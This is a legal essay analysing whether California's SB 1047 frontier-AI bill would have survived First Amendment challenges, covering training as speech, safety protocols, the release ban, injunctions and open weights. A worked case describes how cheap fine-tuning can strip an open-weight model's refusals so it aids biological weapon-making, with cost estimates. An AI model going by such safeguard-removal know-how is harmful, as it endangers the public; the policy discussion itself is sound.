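Training a large model is probably conduct that a state may regulate, and most of what SB 1047 required before training would not have raised a free speech question. The safety protocol is a harder case because it would have required developers to write something and dealt partly with what a model might tell people. Opponents such as Chamber of Progress, who complained about the "creation of speech", overlooked the court decisions that would have helped them most. The Supreme Court has since made clear that calling a law a safety law, as the bill's defenders did, doesn't settle the free speech question.

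### Cases that protect the making of speech

The objection to regulating how a model is created starts from a sound premise. Courts give some protection to the steps that come before publication, because a state that cannot ban a book could do the same damage by banning typewriters.

The Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's tax on paper and ink in *Minneapolis Star*. The tax exempted the first $100,000 worth that a publisher used each year, so only the largest newspapers paid it, and one company paid about two-thirds of the total in 1974. Although buying ink expresses nothing, the Court later explained in *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986) that it had demanded a stronger justification than usual because the burden fell almost exclusively on newspapers. An opponent of SB 1047 could have argued that the bill's $100 million threshold likewise confined its duties to a handful of companies.

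In *Anderson v. City of Hermosa Beach* (2010), the Ninth Circuit struck down a California town's ban on tattoo parlours, which the town had adopted over worries about needles and infection. The court held that the First Amendment protects the tattoo, the act of tattooing and the business of selling tattoos, reasoning that courts had never given the act of painting less protection than the picture. It suggested that the town regulate how tattooists work rather than ban their parlours.

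The same court extended this reasoning to cameras in *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Wasden* (2018). After activists released a secretly filmed video of workers abusing dairy cows, Idaho made it a crime to record an agricultural facility's operations without the owner's consent. The state argued that filming was conduct, but the court held that making a recording is speech and struck down that part of the law. A federal trial judge in California must follow both decisions, so they would have helped an opponent of the bill far more than the withdrawn opinion in *Bernstein*.

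*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) goes further in one respect, because it concerned data that nobody had composed. Pharmacies sold records of what each doctor prescribed, and drug companies' salespeople used them to tailor their pitches. Vermont restricted the sale and use of the records for marketing. The Supreme Court struck the law down, and Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that creating and disseminating information is speech. That statement is the best support for John Villasenor's argument, which Rinehart repeated, that a company may have a right to train a model on data it lawfully holds. But Kennedy left open whether such records might be an exception. The Court applied close scrutiny anyway because Vermont's law singled out drug marketers and what they wanted to say.

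### Is a trained model the kind of thing these cases protect?

Hermosa Beach and Idaho both lost because the activities they restricted, tattooing and video recording, produce expression. Training a model is a very large calculation, so to use either case against SB 1047, an opponent must also show that the trained model is itself expression or a tool made for producing it.

It is doubtful that the weights of a large general-purpose model are expression. The claim that a model is a tool for expression is easier to defend. People use language models to draft letters and essays, and the Legislature wrote in the bill's findings that AI could "push the bounds of human creativity and capacity". But as a tool, a model would get only the protection that ink got in *Minneapolis Star*, which is mainly protection against special burdens.

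In December 2024, FIRE argued more broadly that the First Amendment protects the production of knowledge, and that the law should treat the tools for producing it as "legally inseparable from the knowledge itself". One of its examples was an AI system that had reportedly helped a laboratory discover 44 percent more materials, in a study that MIT disowned the following year. Such a system need not write anything, so this theory would protect far more than language models. It would also protect microscopes, centrifuges and virus laboratories, but researchers who use these must still follow safety rules.

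The fullest argument that training is speech came in a lawsuit over a different law. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, filed in April 2026, xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, challenged a Colorado statute that required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI systems used in hiring, lending and similar decisions. The company argued that "AI companies engage in speech when designing, training, and fine-tuning a model", just as video game makers do when they design a game.

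It gave a simplified example from basketball. A model might link the word "basketball" to Denver's Nikola Jokić with a strength of 0.6 and to Oklahoma City's Shai Gilgeous-Alexander with a strength of 0.3, and so name Jokić as the best player. A developer who supports Oklahoma City could fine-tune the model on selected examples until the link to Gilgeous-Alexander rose to 0.9, and the model would then name him instead.

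Real models don't store an opinion in a single number, but a developer can deliberately train a model to express a view. The argument that training is expression is weaker for the first stage of training, and SB 1047 imposed its early duties before that stage. According to xAI's own complaint, the model spends that stage learning to predict the next word or part of a word in a large collection of text. Choosing the text takes judgement. But xAI also explains that developers look for variety so that the model can handle many subjects and tasks, and it is hard to find a message in that aim.

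The US Justice Department joined the case later that month but based its own complaint on the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In May, Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) reported that xAI would seek a preliminary injunction only after Colorado adopted rules under the statute or a replacement.

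### Ordinary rules for people who speak

New York's highest court applied the intermediate test from *O'Brien* to the order closing the adult bookshop in *Arcara* and found a year's closure broader than necessary. The Supreme Court held that no First Amendment test applied. Chief Justice Warren Burger pointed out that every penalty has some effect on speech. A person who pays damages has less money for political advertisements, and a thief in prison can't speak in public places. A bookseller must obey a law like anyone else unless the law targets expressive conduct or inevitably singles out speakers.

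Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1986), concurring in *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.*, gave the example of a newscaster arrested for a traffic violation. She thought the case would be different if a city used its nuisance law as a pretext to close a bookstore for selling indecent books.

Words can also be part of conduct that a state may forbid. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), a union of ice sellers picketed an ice company to make it stop supplying non-union sellers. Missouri law prohibited the company from agreeing to do so. The Supreme Court upheld an order against the picketing because its purpose was to bring about that unlawful agreement.

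*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* concerned speech required by a law that regulates conduct. Congress had threatened to withhold federal money from universities whose law schools gave military recruiters less access than other employers. A school that sent emails or posted notices for other employers had to do so for the military as well. The Court held that the law regulated the schools' conduct, not their speech, and that the emails and notices were incidental. It compared the law to a ban on racial discrimination in hiring, which regulates conduct even though it requires an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only".

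### The duties before training

If a duty in SB 1047 would apply equally to a model that designs proteins and never writes a sentence, the state was probably worried about something other than words. The bill covered such a model in principle, because it defined artificial intelligence by its ability to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments", which includes protein sequences as well as text. xAI used a similar comparison against Colorado, complaining that the state's law ignored systems when they worked on protein folding but burdened the same systems when they dealt with applications for jobs or credit.

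The models closest to SB 1047's threshold in 2024 were built largely around language. ESM3, one of the largest protein models of the time, took about 10^24 operations to train, a hundredth of the threshold. An opponent could therefore have argued that the bill singled out language models in effect, as Minnesota's tax on ink and paper had singled out newspapers. But hardly anyone except a publisher buys large quantities of ink and newsprint, whereas the bill would have covered a developer of any kind of model who used and spent enough on computing. Its effect on language models resulted from the state of the market in 2024 and was not inevitable, as *Arcara* requires it to be.

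The duty to secure models against theft is the easiest to classify as conduct, because thieves could do as much harm with a protein model as with a chatbot. The duty depended on the size and cost of the training run and on the model's risks, and a developer could comply without changing what the model wrote. Compliance would have cost developers money, as fire codes cost bookshops money, but that alone would not make the duty a restriction on speech.

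The shutdown requirement also regulated conduct, since it applied regardless of what the model produced. The California Legislature also told developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, which is a concern about machinery rather than speech. Rinehart's objection to the kill switch would apply if an official ordered a company to turn off a chatbot because of its answers about the governor. A court would then look for the kind of pretext that O'Connor described.

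SB 1047 also required companies that rented out large computing clusters to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. These duties applied whatever the customer used the computing power for, including simulating the weather. That distinguishes them from a law making paper merchants identify everyone who bought enough newsprint for a large newspaper, which would rightly make a court suspicious.

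The protocol shows the limits of the protein comparison. The developer of a protein model would also have had to write a protocol and publish a redacted copy, and a law that makes a company publish a document compels speech whatever the company's product does. *FAIR* is a good answer to that objection for the writing requirement alone. A factory required to have an evacuation plan must write it down, but the purpose of the writing is to make the evacuation work. SB 1047 used the protocol in much the same way. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it, and it had to make compliance a condition of training, operating or even possessing the model.

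A requirement to publish a plan is harder to call incidental to regulating conduct, since a developer can follow an unpublished plan just as well. xAI has also sued over a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Jenner & Block reported that a trial judge had refused to block that law and that xAI had appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

The precautions required in the protocol raise a separate difficulty. They had to satisfy a duty of reasonable care to avoid "producing" a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They might include leaving toxins out of a protein model's training data, or leaving published papers on making viruses more infectious out of a language model's. The bill did not mention filtering data, and a developer could have chosen other precautions. But if the Attorney General had faulted a company for training on such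 papers, the state would have been objecting to their content. xAI made a related argument about Colorado's duty of care, saying that every way of meeting it meant altering the training data, the model's internal design or the fine-tuning.

Chamber of Progress's complaint about creation would have been stronger if the final bill had kept the ban on starting dangerous training runs. A developer whose model counted as expression could then have compared itself to the tattooist whom Hermosa Beach had barred from working there at all. The final bill's duties were closer to the hygiene rules that the Ninth Circuit suggested instead of a ban.

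### Why calling it conduct does not settle the matter

The protein comparison can show what a legislature was worried about, but it can't prove that a law never restricts speech. Federal law, for example, bans "material support" for foreign terrorist organisations, including money, weapons, training and expert advice. A group of Americans wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The government argued that the ban regulated conduct and that the milder *O'Brien* test applied.

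In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court accepted that material support for foreign terrorist groups "most often does not take the form of speech at all". But the plaintiffs would have broken the law by talking, so the Court applied a more demanding test. The government still won. The Court stressed that the ban covered only speech to the groups, under their direction, or in coordination with them, and that anyone remained free to speak and write about them independently.

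The Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a therapist in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, under threat of a fine, probation or the loss of their licence. Kaley Chiles only talked with her clients, and she didn't dispute that the state could ban physical treatments such as electric shocks. Two lower courts ruled against her, reasoning that the law regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally. On 31 March the Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one.

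Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the question is whether a law regulates speech "in the case at hand", whatever the government calls the law and even if it usually regulates conduct. He compared Chiles to Paul Cohen, whom California had charged with disturbing the peace for wearing a jacket with an obscene anti-draft slogan in a courthouse. That charge often involves conduct such as brawling, but Cohen had only displayed words.

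Gorsuch recognised that a law on conduct can restrict speech without facing strict scrutiny. One example, for which he cited *Giboney*, is when the speech is closely connected to separate unlawful conduct. Another is when the law restricts an expressive act for reasons unrelated to its message, such as a ban on outdoor fires that stops a protester from burning a flag. Colorado's law fit neither description. It let counsellors support a client's identity but forbade them to help a client who wanted to change it.

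That law would have passed a comparison like the one with proteins, since it applied equally to a therapist who used electric shocks without speaking. It still failed as applied to Chiles. California therefore could not have defended SB 1047 by arguing that most of its duties concerned machinery. A court would have examined how each duty affected the developer who sued.

This closer look changes little for SB 1047's security and shutdown requirements. Colorado would have punished Chiles for what she told her clients, whereas SB 1047 imposed duties on companies because they used enormous amounts of computing power, and the state wanted the weights secured for reasons unrelated to any message. Gorsuch did not hold that every activity involving information is speech, and his ruling left Colorado's rules on physical treatments in place.

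*Chiles* matters more when a model's danger lies in its words. SB 1047's definition of critical harm included both cyberattacks that a model conducted and those for which it provided precise instructions. A model that breaks into a power grid's computers is not communicating with anyone in the relevant sense, but if a model's output counts as speech, one that explains how to break in resembles the Americans in *Holder*, who wanted to teach a skill. A developer could have argued that a protocol aimed at such explanations restricted speech based on content, even if the same protocol would have been plainly lawful for a protein model.

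Salib and colleagues had an answer to this in 2024 that now looks weaker. They imagined a rule requiring a developer to restrict or shelve a model if testers could get it to design a new biological weapon. They compared this to a burn ban in a dry year, which is valid even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. But a burn ban applies whatever the effigy represents, while someone testing a language model has to read its answer and judge the content.

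The professors also thought that the hazardous capabilities covered by the bill would "almost certainly" fall within the exceptions for speech that is integral to crime or materially assists foreign terrorists. Gorsuch described the first exception as requiring a close causal connection to separately unlawful conduct, and a company training a general-purpose model usually has no particular crime in mind. The speech in *Holder* was direct help to known terrorist groups. But these were fallback arguments to the professors' main one, that a model's answers are not human expression. *Chiles* doesn't contradict that argument, because it concerned a woman talking to her clients.

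California could not have relied entirely on the long history of negligence law to defend SB 1047. Colorado had compared its ban to malpractice suits, in which courts can hold professionals liable for bad advice. The Supreme Court replied that a malpractice plaintiff must prove an injury, and that this requirement leaves room for speech. SB 1047 borrowed its standard of reasonable care from negligence law, but it would have let the Attorney General seek a penalty before anyone was hurt if a violation posed an imminent threat.

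The justices disagreed about how far the ruling in *Chiles* should reach. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, thought it would prevent states from regulating medical care that involves talking. Justice Elena Kagan joined the majority, but in a separate opinion with Justice Sonia Sotomayor she wrote that a law based on content but neutral between viewpoints would raise "a different and more difficult question". She noted that the Court has often relaxed its scrutiny when there was no real danger that the government was suppressing ideas. Colorado had taken a side in a public argument about sexuality and gender, whereas a rule against releasing a model that gives instructions for a biological weapon depends on content but doesn't favour any opinion. A challenge to SB 1047 on this point would therefore have raised the question Kagan left open.

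## Did the bill restrain publication of models, or require care before release?

SB 1047 did both. Most of its release rules required a developer to test a model and take reasonable care, but one clause banned release if an unreasonable risk remained. The speech objection is strongest against this clause, because posting weights publicly looks much more like publishing than training a model does. The bill didn't require a licence like the one Daniel Bernstein needed for his encryption code, although its text contained something close to that requirement for two weeks in the summer of 2024. The Attorney General's power to ask a judge for an injunction was the provision in the final text most open to a charge of censorship.

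### The clause that barred release

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) barred developers from making a covered model available to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable a critical harm". The clause also applied to "covered model derivatives", meaning copies and some modified versions.

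The June wording was broader, prohibiting release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable" a critical harm. A developer might struggle to rule out that someone could use a powerful model to help cause a catastrophe. The final version prohibited release only if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

The release ban did not mention reasonable care, unlike the developer's main duty in the final text. Read literally, it could have applied to a developer that tested a model thoroughly, misjudged the risk and released it. A judge could have avoided that result by borrowing from negligence law, which treats a risk as unreasonable only if a sensible person would have recognised it and declined to take it. The bill listed four factors for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, but none for deciding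 whether a risk was unreasonable.

It was also unclear whether a model's benefits could make a risk reasonable. Understanding AI gave the example of a model that helps attackers break into computers but helps defenders even more, and found it hard to predict whether Meta could use that defence in court. Negligence law suggests that it could. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a person is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

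B < P × L

Suppose that withholding a model's weights would cost the developer and the public $50 million in lost benefits. For a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage, the formula would require the developer to withhold them only if publication raised the chance of the attack by more than 10 percentage points. For a biological weapon causing a pandemic and $100 billion of damage, an increase of more than 0.05 percentage points, or one chance in 2,000, would be enough. Nobody can measure such probabilities well, and SB 1047 did not tell judges to use the formula. But the example shows that "unreasonable" could have been quite a demanding standard for biological weapons and a fairly lenient one for cyberattacks.

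### Comparing the ban with a licence

In *Freedman v. Maryland*, the film censorship case that Judge Fletcher relied on in *Bernstein*, Ronald Freedman had shown a film at his Baltimore theatre without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland convicted him even though it admitted that the censors would have approved the film. When the law requires a licence to publish, publishing without one is illegal even if the material is harmless. Under the final text of SB 1047, a developer that had done the required testing could have released a safe model without anyone's permission.

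The Supreme Court reversed Freedman's conviction. It reasoned that a censor's business is to censor, and that an exhibitor may not think one film worth a lawsuit. In an earlier Maryland case, winning on appeal had taken six months. The Court therefore required the censor to start the lawsuit and to prove that the law did not protect the film. It also required the short deadline and prompt court review that Fletcher looked for in *Bernstein*.

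The table compares the encryption rules with the two versions of SB 1047.

| | Encryption export rules | SB 1047, June text | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | Commerce Department officials | The developer; from 2028, also an auditor accredited by the state | The developer |
| When | Before publication | Before release | Before release, though the Attorney General could sue before or after |
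| Standard | Consistent with US national security and foreign policy interests | No unreasonable risk that the model can cause or enable a critical harm | No unreasonable risk that the model will cause or materially enable a critical harm |
| Time limit | 90 days to decide or refer to the President, who had no deadline | None for the auditor | No waiting period |
| Court review | None for a refusal | None provided for a refused certificate | The Attorney General had to sue and prove a violation |
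| Publishing without approval | Unlawful, however harmless the code | Unlawful from 2028 | No approval needed |

The final text came much closer to meeting Freedman's requirements than the encryption rules did. The state had to sue and prove its case, and a judge decided. The bill's standard was also narrower, because it tied the loose phrase "unreasonable risk" to a list of catastrophes. The encryption rules used inconsistency with foreign policy as their standard, which an official could apply to almost anything.

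One advantage of a licence is that a publisher who obtains it can publish without fear. Under SB 1047, developers would have had nobody to ask for permission. They would have had to judge the risk themselves, and might have learned only in court that the Attorney General disagreed. It is reasonable to complain about this uncertainty, but Bernstein's complaint was a different one.

The June text came much closer to a licence. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the state's Frontier Model Division before releasing a covered model. The clause set no deadline for the auditor and provided no appeal. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recommended the clause, but wrote in the same document that the bill did not create a "state-sponsored licensing regime". That was true in the narrow sense that the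 auditor would be a private firm, but state law would still have forbidden release without the auditor's approval.

This clause was still in the bill on 1 July, when Wiener told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz that developers needed no permission from the government. The amended text that the California Legislature printed on 3 July supported his assurance much better, because it removed the clause and required only an annual audit.

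Even the June certificate might not have had to meet the *Freedman* requirements. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for large gatherings in public parks, the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit system does not have to meet them. Such a system needs only standards clear enough to limit officials' discretion and let a court review their decisions. California could have argued that its auditors would check safety procedures, not ideas. Opponents could have replied that an auditor can't check whether a language model gives dangerous instructions without reading its answers.

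Officials can also censor without a formal licence. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable, and police officers then visited them. The Supreme Court treated this as an unlawful prior restraint even though the commission had no power to ban a book. SB 1047 required developers to send the Attorney General a redacted safety protocol before training, so the state would often have known about a model well before its release. An Attorney General who used that knowledge to threaten companies over political views in their models' output would have faced the same objection as the commission. But the bill gave him no role in approving models, and a court would have needed evidence of such threats.

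### When a judge could stop a release

Jay Near published *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis newspaper that accused local officials of protecting gangsters and regularly vilified Jews. A Minnesota law let judges shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a judge permanently barred Near from publishing one. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned the order 5–4. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that officials who thought Near had lied about them could sue him for libel afterwards, but the state could not suppress future issues. He allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

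SB 1047's financial penalties, unlike the order against Near, would have followed publication. A developer could have released its model, defended its judgement in court and paid only if it lost. Chamber of Progress was therefore wrong to call the whole bill a prior restraint, even if weights are speech. An injunction against a planned release, however, is the kind of order at issue in *Near*.

Between June and August, the legislature loosened the conditions for an injunction and tightened those for a penalty. In June, a court could issue an injunction only after physical harm, property damage or theft, or when there was an imminent threat to public safety, but it could impose a penalty without any of these. The final text applied the condition to penalties instead of injunctions. In May, Wiener had described the power to stop a release as limited to imminent threats, but the final text no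 longer contained that limit. His July letter said the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe occurred, which was not true of either version.

A judge could have refused an injunction the Attorney General asked for, but California law makes injunctions easier for public bodies to obtain. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the state's Supreme Court set out the rule for laws that expressly provide for injunctions. If the government shows that it will probably win at trial, the court presumes that a violation would harm the public more than the order would harm the defendant. The defendant can rebut that presumption.

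For an open-weight model, a court order would have had to come before release to do much good, since a judge can make a company remove its files but can't retrieve the copies others have downloaded. The Attorney General might not have known of the danger in time, because a developer would not have had to submit its statement of compliance until 30 days after release. But he might have heard of it from a public announcement or from an employee, whom the bill would have protected for reporting it.

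If he had then asked for an emergency order, the result would have depended heavily on whether weights are speech. The weights of the large general-purpose models covered by the bill probably are not, so a judge could have treated the case much like a request to stop the sale of a dangerous machine. If they were speech, the state would have struggled to get an order before trial. In *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007), the California Supreme Court allowed an injunction against repeating statements about a bar, but only because the trial court had already found those statements defamatory after a trial.

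The state could also have relied on the exception in *Near* for information about troop movements. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He compared the article to that information, although its author said he had used only public sources. The government dropped the case about six months later, after other publications had printed similar material, so no appeals court decided whether Warren was right. His ruling gives some support for an order against releasing a model that could help people make a weapon of mass destruction, but it is a weak precedent. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop publication of the Pentagon Papers, and Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government needed to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A general fear of what a model might do would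 not have met that test.

### A worked case: safeguards that fine-tuning removes

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing power to train a language model. Understanding AI put the 2024 price of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million, so the company's spending would buy about 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and the bill would cover the model. The company wants to publish the weights. The model refuses to help anyone make a biological weapon, but the company's testers find that a little fine-tuning makes it help.

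Fine-tuning of this kind is cheap. Jeremy Howard's *What policy makers need to know about AI* describes a modified version of Qwen 2, a Chinese open-weight model, that took about 0.03 percent as long to fine-tune as the original took to train. The same share of $150 million is $45,000. The Assembly privacy committee's staff compared the amounts of training data, using figures from OpenAI and a leaked description of GPT-4. A model's behaviour may start to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words, whereas GPT-4's training reportedly used 13 trillion.

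What the company may do depends on what information the model can provide once it stops refusing. If it only repeats what people can read in a library, its answers fall outside the definition of critical harm and the company can probably publish it. The June text excluded harm from any publicly accessible information, but the final text excluded it only if an ordinary person could reasonably get the information elsewhere. Harm from a method scattered across obscure technical papers might therefore still count. Suppose the unlocked model can guide a beginner through steps he couldn't have worked out from other sources.

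Under the June text, the company had to write a protocol before training the model and send a copy to the Frontier Model Division. The protocol had to name tests and results that would give reasonable assurance about both the model and its derivatives. Derivatives included any version fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, about $30 million of computing at the same prices. The company has just learned that $45,000 is enough to make the model dangerous, so it cannot give that assurance and is not allowed to publish the weights.

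If the company published anyway, an executive would have to certify within 30 days, under penalty of perjury, that it had complied. One who had seen the test results could not honestly sign. Y Combinator exaggerated when it warned of jail for failing to anticipate misuse, since perjury requires a deliberate lie, but in this case the company would have anticipated the misuse. The company would also risk a penalty of up to $15 million, or $45 million for a repeat violation, even if nobody was hurt. A court could order it to delete the model if someone was hurt or a threat was imminent.

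The final text required reasonable care instead of reasonable assurance. The company would have to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them and take reasonable care to install safeguards. Within 30 days of any release, it would have to send the Attorney General a signed statement assessing the harms the model might cause, though no longer under penalty of perjury.

The company would be unwise to rely on a gap in the bill's definition of a derivative. The final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, apparently because the legislature had added the same dollar figure to two definitions. Under a literal reading, the $45,000 version is neither a covered model nor a derivative. But the weights that the company wants to publish are themselves a covered model. Once they were published, a terrorist would need only $45,000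 and some technical skill, and a judge could easily find that publishing them materially enabled the attack. The protocol also had to explain how the company's tests dealt with later modifications, including fine-tuning.

The developer would still have several lawful choices. It could sell access to the model while keeping the weights, screening requests and refusing to let customers fine-tune away the safeguards, if these measures reduced the risk enough. It could retrain the model without the dangerous material, test it again and publish the new weights if the danger was gone. It could also let outside experts evaluate the original, because the clause restricted commercial and public availability and made an exception for reasonable evaluation.

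The release ban also left the company free to publish its training program, a paper on its methods and a smaller model below the threshold. The company could announce that fine-tuning had defeated its safeguards and explain why this worried its researchers. It could contribute a good deal to scientific debate without releasing the weights, though other researchers would find its results harder to check.

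If the company published the original weights in violation of the final text, the maximum penalties would again be $15 million and $45 million, but only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The company could also have to pay damages, including punitive damages, and the state's legal fees. If nobody misused the model and no threat was imminent, the Attorney General could still ask a judge to order the company to take the files down, although the order might accomplish little.

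### Did the bill amount to a ban on open weights?

Wiener answered Y Combinator's charge of a "de facto ban" on open-source AI much better on the shutdown rule than on the testing rule.

Wiener told his critics that the duty to shut a model down ended once the model left the developer's possession. The staff of the Assembly privacy committee agreed, writing that downloaded models would not contain an "immutable kill switch". The June wording was less clear than either suggested. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the training, "a covered model" or all derivatives controlled by the developer, and it mentioned control only for the derivatives. Andreessen Horowitz therefore had a fair point, although an unmodified copy also counted as a derivative, which supported Wiener's reading. The final text resolved this by limiting the shutdown to covered models "controlled by a developer".

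The bill still required developers to prevent harm from modified versions of their models, which had always been the larger obstacle to publishing weights. *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real, Part II*, a defence of the bill in the Accountable AI newsletter, argued that Meta would be responsible for its own model but "not for versions run by others". That was true of the shutdown requirement, but the developer also had to consider what others might do with the model before releasing it. The committee's staff doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of every version fine-tuned with nearly a third of the original computing power.

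Understanding AI concluded that Meta might be able to comply only by keeping its model weights private. It added that cautious lawyers at large companies would probably advise against release if one plausible reading of the law exposed the company to millions of dollars in liability. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses".

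Some of the bill's defenders accepted that it would restrict some open release. Salib and colleagues had conceded this in Lawfare, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that if SB 1047 stopped a company from publishing, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". Both were more candid than Wiener, who said the bill did "nothing to stifle" open-source development. But Mowshowitz assumed that only dangerous models would stay private, and a company might also withhold a safe model because its lawyers are nervous.

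Courts applying the First Amendment sometimes consider whether fear of liability will deter lawful speech. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. The Court reasoned that a bookseller would stock only what he had read, and the public would lose lawful books along with unlawful ones. Opponents of SB 1047 could have made the same argument if they established that model weights are speech. Their argument would have been weaker than the bookseller's, because a developer has the time and money to test a $100 million model and the bill's main duty was only to take reasonable care.

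Howard offered the most developed alternative, which was for the state to regulate only deployment. He defined release as giving someone else a model's weights and code, and deployment as running a system that uses them, whether for customers or inside the company. ChatGPT is a deployment of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI had for years released few of its important language models. A law aimed at release would therefore mainly burden companies like Meta that publish weights, while a law aimed at deployment would apply to everyone who puts a model to use. Howard also argued that no developer can prove a general-purpose model safe when anyone can modify it, so requiring proof of safety before release would amount to a prohibition.

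Howard's proposal to regulate deployment would have removed most of the constitutional problem, because the state would have had no rule against publishing weights. But it would have given up the last chance to stop the most dangerous uses, because a terrorist who downloads a model will not comply with rules on deployment, and the developer cannot recall the file. Howard acknowledged that such rules can make behaviour illegal but cannot prevent it. He also overstated what the bill demanded. Neither the June text nor the final one required proof that a model could never cause harm. A developer could publish a model that anyone could modify, as long as the remaining risk of catastrophe was not unreasonable.

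Calling the final bill a "de facto ban" is too broad. It would not have affected any open-weight model available when it passed, since even the largest version of Llama 3.1 fell below its threshold. For later models, it would have banned open release when cheap modification could make the model capable of causing a catastrophe, and it might have discouraged release when the developer was unsure.

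Howard's article also shows why open weights can matter to free expression whether or not the weights are speech. The original Qwen 2 answered that Taiwan had never been a country and that reports of detention camps in Xinjiang were lies. The modified version described Taiwan as a sovereign state with a disputed status and said that an estimated one million or more people had been detained in Xinjiang. Its makers could retrain the model this way because the weights were public. The same technique also removes safety measures, and a developer that publishes its weights cannot permit only the removal of political censorship. SB 1047 did not prohibit either kind of modification in itself, but it required a developer to consider, before publishing, whether the model could help cause a catastrophe without its safeguards.

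## Would the bill have survived a First Amendment challenge?

Most of SB 1047 would probably have survived. The duties to secure a model and to be able to shut it down would have stood even if a court had accepted all the opponents' arguments about weights and outputs. It is harder to predict whether the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk would have survived. A judge who saw weights as functional objects would have upheld it easily, but one who thought the ban depended on the content of a model's outputs would have applied strict scrutiny, and California might then have lost.

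### Attacking the whole bill

Opponents could have sued in two ways. In a facial challenge, the plaintiff asks a court to strike down a law, or one provision of it, for everyone. In an as-applied challenge, the plaintiff asks the court only to stop the state from enforcing the law against the plaintiff's own conduct. Critics who called SB 1047 unconstitutional as a whole were describing a facial challenge, which is much harder to win.

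The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media platforms remove and rank their users' posts, and the trade group NetChoice challenged both laws on their face. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had considered little besides Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, and had not determined whether the laws also covered direct messages, Gmail's filters or customer reviews on Etsy.

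Under *Moody*, a judge must first determine everything a law covers and then decide which applications violate the First Amendment. The judge can strike down the whole law only if the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. In April 2025 the Fifth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out an injunction against a Mississippi internet law because the trial judge had not done this analysis.

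A facial challenge to all of SB 1047 would almost certainly have failed this test. The bill covered computer security, record-keeping by data centres and retaliation against employees, and its duties applied to models that design molecules as well as to chatbots. Opponents would have done better to challenge only the release ban. But that clause also restricted more than publishing a dangerous model's weights, since it covered selling access to the model and using it inside the company. Opponents could have replied that nearly every model near the threshold was a language model. They could have cited *Moody*, in which the Court accepted that a law's principal applications might deserve extra weight.

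The best plaintiff would have been a single developer that wanted to publish a particular model, because it could have avoided the comparison that *Moody* requires. The developer would have had to show a real prospect that the Attorney General would sue, and a win would have protected only that developer at first.

### If weights and outputs are speech

A court might accept that publishing weights is speech and that a model's answers are speech too. Barthold, who regards a developer's choice of training data and guardrails as editorial control, finds some support for the second premise in *Moody*. The case is an imperfect fit, because the Court was protecting platforms from having to carry posts they wanted to exclude, and SB 1047 didn't require any model to carry a message. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also asked in a separate opinion whether a platform that leaves its moderation to an AI system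 is still making an expressive choice. Barthold thinks her doubt is legally wrong and unworkable in practice.

Even on these premises, many of the duties would not have been restrictions on speech. Opponents' best response would have been that the bill's burdens fell mainly on companies engaged in expression. The Supreme Court considered a similar claim in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), over a federal law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The justices acknowledged that they had no clear framework for laws that regulate non-expressive activity but disproportionately burden speakers. They assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and unanimously upheld the law. A judge could have treated SB 1047's security and shutdown duties the same way.

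The release ban would have needed closer attention, and the first issue would have been whether it was content-based.

### Is a rule about dangerous instructions content-based?

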